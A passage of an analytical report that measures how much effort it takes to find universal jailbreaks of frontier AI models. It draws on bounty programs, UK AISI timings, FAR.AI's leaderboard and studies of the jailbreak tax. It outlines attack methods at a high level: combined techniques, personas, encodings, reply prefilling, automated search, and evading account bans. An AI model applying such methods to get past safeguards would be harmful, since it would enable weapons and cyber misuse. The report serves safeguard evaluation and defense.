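| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | $15,000 | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
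| Anthropic demo, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal, one borderline |
| Anthropic, older design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000–$35,000 | 695,000 queries | Four universal |
| Anthropic, exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | $25,000–$35,000 | 226,000 queries | One universal |
| Anthropic, two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | $35,000 | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, some by outside experts |
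| Anthropic, final design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $35,000 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, permanent program | Latest model | $35,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not given | Not given |
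| OpenAI, permanent program | GPT-5.6 onward | $50,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Agent contest, 2025 | 22 models | $171,800 | 1.8 million attempts | All 22 broken |
| Follow-up agent contest | 13 models | $40,000 | 272,000 attempts | All 13 broken |
| Arena relaunch, October 2026 | AI agents | $300,000 | Not known at launch | Not known at launch |

### How much does a null result show?

Anthropic's headline for its first bounty was that more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. A simple calculation shows how much that rules out. Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then

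*P(no finds) = e^(−rT)*

If testers find no universal jailbreak in *T* hours, we reject at 95% confidence any rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*T*. This limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours for 3,000 hours of testing, and about one per 1,600 hours for the central estimate of 4,720 hours.

This is only an upper limit on the true rate. The bounty's results are consistent with a rate of one per 2,000 hours, one per million hours or zero.

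The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. That rate is below the limit of one per 1,000 hours, so this result is consistent with the bounty's. The results would be consistent even if the two systems were equally strong. If the true rate were one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find nothing 44% of the time, and a 4,720-hour test would find nothing 28% of the time. The bounty's null result is therefore not good evidence that the prototype, despite its extra refusals, was harder to break than the demo system.

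The demo's true rate is also very uncertain, because the estimate is based on only one find. The 95% interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. Including the borderline jailbreak would double the estimated rate to one per 1,850 hours, which is still below the limit.

By the same calculation, the result for Anthropic's final design looks less impressive. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours, which gives an upper limit of one per 580 hours. That is looser than the limit for the 2024 prototype. If the final design were as easy to break as the demo system, a test of this length would still find none about 63% of the time.

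### Are skill and effort constant?

All these limits assume that every hour has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, but the demo's results suggest that the chance was higher in later hours. The four entrants who passed all eight levels all finished in the last two of the seven days. If they had been equally likely to finish at any point, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Effort may have risen after Anthropic announced the prizes, but it is more likely that people needed time to learn how the classifiers behaved.

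A short program can find nothing simply because it ended too soon. Assuming even effort throughout, entrants had spent about 2,640 hours on Anthropic's demo after five days, and nobody had passed every level. If the demo had stopped then, the formula would have given an upper limit of one success per 880 hours. In the next two days, entrants passed every level at a rate of one per 260 hours, more than three times that limit.

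In the follow-up agent contest, by contrast, successes rose in proportion to attempts on every model, so the overall success rate stayed roughly constant. The constant-rate assumption fits that contest better than it fits universal jailbreaks because the contest had many separate targets, some of them easy, whereas a universal jailbreak is one long problem on which most early work produces no visible result.

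Skill also varies widely among testers. In the bounty on Anthropic's older design, the people who found universal jailbreaks needed 27 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the total hours for that bounty, but at the pace of the later testers, its 695,000 queries would take about 6,100 hours, or one universal jailbreak per 1,500 hours of testing across all participants. Part of the gap arises because the 27-hour average excludes everyone who failed, but an average over all participants is still a poor guide to what the best can do.

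This can mislead. Suppose 180 people each spend 26 hours on a bounty, but only two are skilled enough to find a universal jailbreak, each at an average rate of one per 50 hours. The program has a 35% chance of finding nothing. If so, the formula gives a limit of about one per 1,560 hours, although either expert could expect to succeed after about a week of full-time work. The limit would be more informative if companies calculated it from the hours of people who had broken similar systems before.

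A large effort does not always make up for a lack of skill and access. Experts broke Anthropic's two-stage system outside the bounty. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then blocked the best one completely. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers knew the exact wording of the safety policies and could see the safeguards' decisions as they happened, so an outsider would probably need longer. AISI's tests also covered cyber misuse, while the bounties covered biology.

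Programs may find it increasingly hard to recruit such people. A few skilled participants probably had a disproportionate effect on the results of the follow-up agent contest, according to the paper about it. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack the leading models now that the work has become more technical, though beginners can still learn it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, so technical training is evidently not essential.

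### Prizes and rules

The size of the prize affects how long skilled people keep trying. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour of participants' effort in the first bounty and about $15 in the demo. Those averages include many people who earned nothing, and someone who found a $25,000 jailbreak in 27 hours made more than $900 an hour. But an expert who is unsure of success may prefer ordinary consulting, and a criminal with a working jailbreak may prefer not to report it.

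OpenAI pays more for conventional security flaws than for jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings, which is more than three times the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. The two kinds of flaw are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that jailbreak prizes could be higher. Non-disclosure agreements also limit the public credit that might compensate winners for a smaller payment.

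Prize rules also affect participants' incentives. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer earned full credit if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of that detail.

Bounty rules can exclude attacks that would work in practice. A set of narrow jailbreaks, one for each question, would have earned $10,000 in OpenAI's first two bounties but at most a discretionary award in the third. Anthropic's permanent program directs reports of flaws in the surrounding software to a separate process, though an attacker could use such flaws to get past a good classifier. In the 2024 bounty, for example, a software error delayed the classifiers' cutoff and made one report seem, at first, to answer all ten questions.

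Other rules make a bounty easier than a real attack. Participants often get free queries, feedback on their answers and a description of the safeguards, and they can trigger the classifiers repeatedly without losing their accounts. OpenAI's test is more realistic in this respect because a winning prompt must avoid moderation, but this rule also excludes a jailbreak that triggers an alarm and still produces the answers before anyone responds.

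## Has the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak risen?

Bounty programs usually publish how many people took part, but rarely how long a skilled attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute times its own experts as they attack AI systems. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one.

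Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. To succeed, a single attack had to get the system to comply with a high share of the harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the later one took much more work. The expert used an already public method against the earlier system, but the later system required a new one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack. By then, its team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

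The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. In its own summary, AISI claims only that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak is increasing for certain models and certain categories of request. This more cautious wording is justified because AISI did not name the two systems, and if they came from different companies, the later one was not a new generation of the earlier one.

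### How much can two tests show?

No later test suggests that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak kept rising at anything like the rate implied by the increase from ten minutes to seven hours. That was a 42-fold increase in 26 weeks, which means the time doubled about every five weeks. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 12,000 hours (7 × 42²), or six years of full-time work.

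The two times measure different kinds of work, which is one reason to doubt the trend. The ten minutes exclude whatever time the inventor of the public method spent on it. If the expert would have needed two hours to invent a new attack on the earlier system, the time needed for invention would have risen only three and a half times, and the rest of the increase would have come from the later system's resistance to public methods. That resistance is valuable, since many more people can copy a jailbreak than invent one. But a developer can make this gain only once, because after the public methods stop working, the time can rise further only if new methods become harder to invent.

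The measured rise also depends on which companies' models are compared. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, has put the time needed to find a universal jailbreak in different companies' latest models at between half an hour and five hours. Comparing one company's weakly defended model with another's well-defended model could therefore show a tenfold rise even if neither company had improved its defenses.

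Chance also affects the comparison, because each time comes from a single success. If the two systems were equally strong and successes arrived at a constant average rate, as in the earlier bounty calculations, the later system would take at least 42 times as long in only one of every 43 pairs of tests. The tests are therefore decent evidence that the later system was harder to break. They are very poor evidence of how much harder, because the same assumption gives a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to 1,600.

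Other evidence also suggests that the effort has risen. In May 2024, AISI needed only basic attacks to jailbreak models, while the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later bounties took an average of 27 hours or more to find. Those are different people attacking different systems, but by 2025 nobody seems to have been breaking the best safeguards against biological misuse in minutes.

### Government tests in 2026

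The next public figures from AISI's team concern computer hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The chatbot was presumably running GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's strongest to date. However, "hacking tips" is a vague term and may mean less than a universal jailbreak.

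The other 2026 figure is for GPT-5.6. AISI broke its cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, according to results OpenAI published in July. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

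| Published | System | Misuse | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier system in AISI's comparison | Biological | 10 minutes, with a public method |
| December 2025 | Later system in AISI's comparison | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new method |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot | Cyber | About 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, with inside access |

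These figures do not continue the fortyfold rise, but they do not show that it has stopped. AISI had inside access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would have sped up its work. The change of subject from biology to cyber misuse is a bigger problem for the comparison. AISI's earlier attacks outside biology sometimes took only about ten minutes, so six hours for cyber misuse could be a large improvement. The figures do rule out a general rule that each new model takes many times longer to break than the last.

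AISI's brief test of Claude Fable 5 in June gives no comparable time for finding a universal jailbreak. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no second edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It did list a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested that model's hacking ability, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

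OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's system card supports this with results from static attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% of the attacks seeking help with severe biological misuse, and Astra resisted 98.2%. For cyber misuse, the rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. Reusing old jailbreaks, which is how AISI's expert broke a system in ten minutes, will therefore be harder on Astra. Static tests are a much weaker guide to how long an expert would take to invent a new one.

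Four private red-teaming organizations tried to invent new jailbreaks. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked behavior that its policies forbid, then rated its severity partly by how much of the model's ability survived. OpenAI's own searches found further jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations. The system card does not give the total expert hours spent on the private tests, so their null result, unlike a bounty's, cannot be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate of discovery.

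### When a program does the searching

In February 2026, AISI researchers reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the trying, the expert hours spent on a jailbreak reflect how long a person took to set up the program. They no longer roughly track the difficulty of the problem, as they do when a person tries ideas by hand.

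Expert hours can be a misleading measure of a system's resistance when the search for jailbreaks is automated. If an expert spends 200 hours building a search program and one hour pointing it at each new system, the first jailbreak takes 201 hours and the tenth takes one, even if all ten systems are equally strong. And if the program needs a month instead of a day to jailbreak a stronger system, the expert's hours hardly change, even though the system has improved.

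A better measure would add up everything the attacker pays for:

*cost = expert hours × wage + queries × price per query + banned accounts × price per account + other computing*

The table applies this to two invented attacks on the same system, leaving out the cost of other computing. Wages are $150 an hour, a query costs $0.002, a replacement account costs $10, and the developer bans each account after 500 queries.

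| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 40 | 2 |
| Queries | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Wages | $6,000 | $300 |
| Query charges | $4 | $400 |
| Replacement accounts | $40 | $4,000 |
| Total | $6,044 | $4,700 |

Automation cuts the expert hours needed for the jailbreak by a factor of 20, but it lowers the dollar cost by less than a quarter because the developer notices the high volume of queries and bans the accounts. Without bans, the automated attack would cost $700. If the developer banned an account after every 100 queries, the attack would cost $20,700, more than three times as much as working by hand.

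Monitoring activity across conversations is the main defense against cheap automated attacks, because a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is easy to notice. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may restrict it, review it manually or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one attacker without cutting off the other users.

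Bans offer limited protection, even if attackers cannot avoid notice by spreading queries over many accounts or preparing on another system. They hinder the search for a jailbreak much more than its use. Once someone has a reliable jailbreak, a few dozen queries may be enough to do harm, and these look far less suspicious than the search did.

Automation had not replaced experts by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 chip-hours, or about 80 years on one chip. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks afterwards, though they may have used programs of their own. Expert guidance also made the searches by Timm and colleagues far more productive.

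Computing time is also an unstable measure of effort. OpenAI counted about 200,000 chip-hours in one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra. It says that better attacking programs now achieve more with the same computing. One of these is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to discover new attacks. If safeguards become twice as hard to break while attacking programs become four times as efficient, the effort needed will fall by half, and the public will be less safe despite the better defenses. To measure both changes, testers would have to run the old and new attacking programs against both the old and new systems.

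### How much of the model's ability survives?

Effort matters only in relation to what the attacker gets for it. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find is a poor bargain if it makes the model stupid. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy*

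If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model answered, so refusals do not raise the tax.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, and there is usually no unguarded version of the model to compare with. Nikolić and colleagues got around both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to decline questions about mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to seem to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They also made a version about unicorns and similar harmless oddities, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version, so that errors caused by strange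 wording would not count as part of the jailbreak tax.

The eight kinds of jailbreak tested varied widely in how much they reduced the model's performance. Many-shot prompts reduced it little, while attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. More capable models did not lose less performance. This suggested that jailbroken models might be less dangerous than the jailbreaks' success rates implied, at least under some attacks.

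But a year later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that a jailbroken model can keep most of its accuracy. They tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7% and still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

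Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question and so could not answer it, while Claude Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Every model above Haiku lost less than a tenth of its accuracy under jailbreaks that rely on role-play or planted instructions. Wei and colleagues had identified the ability to read more kinds of disguised requests as a weakness, and that ability also makes jailbroken answers better.

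The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues also found jailbreaks with almost no tax, and their largest losses came from attacks that reworked the text around each question. Experienced red-teamers created most of the Anthropic study's jailbreaks, and they had reason to keep the answers useful. The studies also used different questions and different generations of models. But the Anthropic researchers ran the same jailbreaks on all five models, which makes their finding about capability more convincing. They advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

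Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. Across all five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agent task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell 40% under some of the jailbreaks. Small losses at each step could add up to a large loss like this over a long task. If a model completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task 60% of the time. A relative drop of 7.7% in the success rate at each step would cut that to 27%, and a drop of 33.1% would cut it to 1%.

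But the best attacks do little to weaken the model. The automated attack that AISI reported in February reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and versions that were better at evading the classifiers did not reduce it more than others did. OpenAI found the same on long agent tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search. Turning the safeguards on cut the jailbreak's success rate to 10.0% at first, and to zero after OpenAI's fixes.

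### What seven hours buys

A successful jailbreak also now gives an attacker more capability. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is far short of carrying it out, but AISI saw no model produce feasible ones before late 2024. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An expert who spent a day breaking a model in 2026 could gain far more than one who spent ten minutes in 2024, so doing harm with a jailbreak can become easier even as finding one becomes much harder.

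However, time to discovery doesn't measure how long a jailbreak keeps working. AISI credits part of the recent progress to developers who find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Suppose one jailbreak takes ten minutes to find and works for 200 days, while another takes seven hours and works for a week. The second takes 42 times as long to find, but 1,200 times as much effort per day of use (an hour compared with three seconds). Quick fixes help only if the developer learns of the jailbreak, and an attacker who needs just one afternoon of answers may finish before anyone notices.

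## How much does resistance vary by developer, kind of misuse and access?

How hard it is to jailbreak one model matters less if an attacker can easily jailbreak another that is nearly as capable. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. The resulting AI Security Leaderboard is the most direct public comparison of how well different developers' models resist universal jailbreaks.

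### How FAR.AI ran the test

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups. Twenty-three could be used on their own, for example by presenting a harmful request as a gap to fill in a technical document. The rest were additions such as personas, planted examples, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. Companies tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, so the researchers usually wrote new versions instead of copying published prompts.

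The researchers tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of these techniques. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, using techniques that tend to work in practice. The red-teamer did not tailor these 500 combinations to any particular model and had to spread them evenly across the 23 main techniques.

The test set contained 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were openly malicious, and the other half stated no bad intent but asked for technical details with little legitimate use. Testing every combination with every request on four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the researchers screened the combinations in stages.

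| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage removes most combinations that fail, with little effort. If success on each request is independent, a combination that works 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of passing, compared with 97% for one that works 75% of the time.

### Two models broke and two held

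| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 tried) | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice (500 tried) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations qualified, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the same experience and tools could therefore expect to jailbreak Grok 4.5 on the first or second try. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

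Expertise made the attacks stronger but did not reveal new kinds of weakness. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranking the domains by success rate gave almost the same order in both searches, with a correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore have found where these models were weak by running a low-effort random search before release.

### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure by dividing its spending on the random search of Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Sixty-three of 1,000 combinations succeeded, or about one in 16, so each combination cost about $3.65 to test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one in 56 succeeded and each cost about $5 to test.

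An appendix to the report gives the more demanding estimate introduced earlier, which assumes an attacker who wants a reliable jailbreak for one particular domain. Excluding biology, a universal jailbreak then costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. In some cases the two methods give very different results. For cyber misuse of Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the appendix's estimate is $206, though a serious attacker could easily afford either.

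FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates a result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count toward that figure, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

No combinations succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of a jailbreak can't be calculated by dividing by the number of successes. As with bounties that find nothing, zero successes in 1,000 tries shows only, at 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to test at least 333 combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak. The true cost could be just above that bound, or there could be no working combination at all.

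The bound depends heavily on the assumed cost of each test. The appendix's exact figure is $14,200 for 333 tests, or about $43 per combination. That may be reasonable for an expensive model, but the appendix gives the same bound for Grok 4.5's biology safeguards. At Grok's $3.65 per combination, 333 tests would cost only about $1,200, so the published bound looks too high.

### Biology gets the most protection

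The researchers also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked it before the model wrote anything. The table averages the results for the two kinds of request and includes the appendix's cost estimates for the two models that were jailbroken.

| Domain | Fable 5: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
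|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain in which Google and SpaceXAI blocked most requests at this early stage, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for their models. The engineering hypothesis predicts this pattern.

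A filter that catches only some requests may not help much. SpaceXAI blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain to jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Defenses other than early blocking can also be effective. OpenAI blocked almost no chemical requests before GPT-5.6 Sol began its reply, but no attack was universal in that domain. FAR.AI could not tell from its test whether the model itself refused or a later check stopped the answer.

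Comparing Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3, also suggests targeted work on biology. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more on it overall. If the model had become better at recognizing harmful requests in general, resistance would probably have risen in more than one domain.

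FAR.AI's test cannot show whether Anthropic and OpenAI improved between generations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already withstood every combination, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not have scored better.

Government testers have also found that resistance varies by subject. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests two reasons for such gaps: developers sometimes build a monitor for only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to filter without obstructing ordinary users. Cyber misuse is harder to block than biological weapons misuse partly because defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

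Safeguards can block some harmful requests on a subject but miss others. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 answered seven of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear threats at least once in ten attempts without a jailbreak.

AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defenses. It adds that companies choose which systems get their best safeguards. A strong result for a company's flagship model therefore doesn't guarantee that its other products are equally well protected.

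### What FAR.AI's test could have missed

FAR.AI used only static attacks, because running adaptive ones against every request would have cost too much. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that the models resist cheap, familiar attacks, but not that they would resist determined experts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol, but in results published the same month, AISI's experts, who had inside access, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round.

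Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. The researchers did not give the models tools or long tasks to carry out as agents. This limits the cyber results most, because an attacker may want a model to break into a system, not just describe how to do it.

The automated graders missed 23.6% of true successes overall, but 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. If the misses in biology were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses cannot be quite that even, since ten biology attacks on Grok 4.3 passed. Still, grading errors could have hidden biology jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, where none passed.

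Grading errors are less likely to explain the results of the two strongest developers. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of Fable 5, and found no successful jailbreaks after reviewing the disputed cases a second time.

Some of the test requests may also have been less dangerous than intended. Outside experts disagreed about whether certain chemistry and explosives requests were clearly harmful, because industry and education use some of the same information. But when the researchers asked the four models to classify the requests, the models labeled all but one of the 360 as harmful or refused to classify them. The jailbroken models were therefore helping with requests they could classify as harmful.

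The July report does not cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out that September. FAR.AI planned to add new models to the leaderboard as companies released them.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, reliably gets it to give detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defenses already in use at other companies. FAR.AI recommends filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activations, and training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's. It also advises developers to test combinations of techniques, because a model that resists each one separately may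 still fail when an attacker combines them.

Failing this standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure means that someone can break the model with easy, known methods that competitors already block. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to newer or adaptive attacks. A company could pass by training its model on these 67 techniques alone, much as OpenAI seems to have done with popular role-play prompts in 2023. FAR.AI intends to revise the list of attacks, which would make this strategy less useful.

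FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. In its announcement, it says every weakness it found can be fixed, which is probably right, though the fixes may not be quick. The full report attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

### Models that anyone can download

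All the models on the leaderboard run on their developers' servers, where the developer can filter requests, ban users and fix weaknesses. An open-weight model runs wherever its user chooses, so the developer has none of these controls. The user can switch off filters, remove trained refusals and write the opening of the model's reply. Writing the opening is a more direct version of the "Absolutely! Here's" trick that Wei and colleagues used on GPT-4.

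The developer of an open-weight model also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A new release may fix a weakness, but an attacker can keep using the old version indefinitely. If researchers find a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can block it for every user within days.

According to FAR.AI's summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. If a closed model takes five hours, an open-weight one would take about 20 minutes. AISI says jailbreaking an open-weight model takes about as long as jailbreaking a closed model from a less careful developer, or a well-defended model on a poorly protected subject. A closed model with weak safeguards may therefore offer little more protection against a skilled attacker than an open one, although its developer can still ban users and add better defenses later.

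DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is highly capable but has little resistance to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. Attackers could get past the safeguards through an ordinary online interface, without downloading and altering the model.

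FAR.AI's researchers exploited this weakness when they built the leaderboard. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful test requests and the sample answers for grading. They also chose open-weight models to rate the more technical requests, because closed models often refused. An attacker refused by one model could likewise switch to another.

More limited kinds of access can also weaken safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data without downloading it. AISI warns that both fine-tuning and interfaces that leave out some of the usual safeguards may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. Testing only the ordinary chat product would miss these weaknesses.

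### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering training data is one of the few defenses that could still work after someone downloads a model. The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns the material. An attacker who removes the refusals from a filtered model would still have to supply the missing information.

AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones. It is not yet clear how precisely developers can do this in practice, and they may, for example, remove material that a vaccine researcher needs. An attacker could try to restore the knowledge by retraining the model on the missing documents or placing them in its prompt. That would take more skill than copying a jailbreak, so removing the data could still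 stop many novices.

Filtering training data seems more promising for biological weapons than for hacking. A developer can try to identify papers about enhancing dangerous viruses and leave them out. But the ability to find flaws in software comes largely from understanding code, which developers want their models to do well.

### What do strong safeguards achieve if attackers can switch models?

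FAR.AI argues that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach. If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try Grok 4.5 next. Some attackers may give up or attract attention before they find a model that helps. But the leaderboard's results suggest that in July 2026 a persistent attacker would soon have found one, except for help with biology.

The argument applies only to models capable enough for the task. If only one model can do something dangerous and it is well defended, jailbreaking a less capable model won't help an attacker. Strong safeguards can therefore delay misuse until a less protected model becomes equally capable.

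AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability until malicious actors can use it in practice. Governments and companies can use this time to strengthen rules and defenses and to apply the same capability to beneficial uses. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly. As more developers can afford to build one, it becomes harder to ensure that all of them protect it.

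In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in capability. The shorter estimate came from a broad index of benchmarks. The longer one, which AISI treats as an upper bound, came from tests of the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. The shorter estimate may understate the gap, because AISI suspects that trailing developers tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks.

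A weakly protected closed model can make the buffer much shorter than the gap between open and closed models. Suppose three models gain the same dangerous ability at different times:

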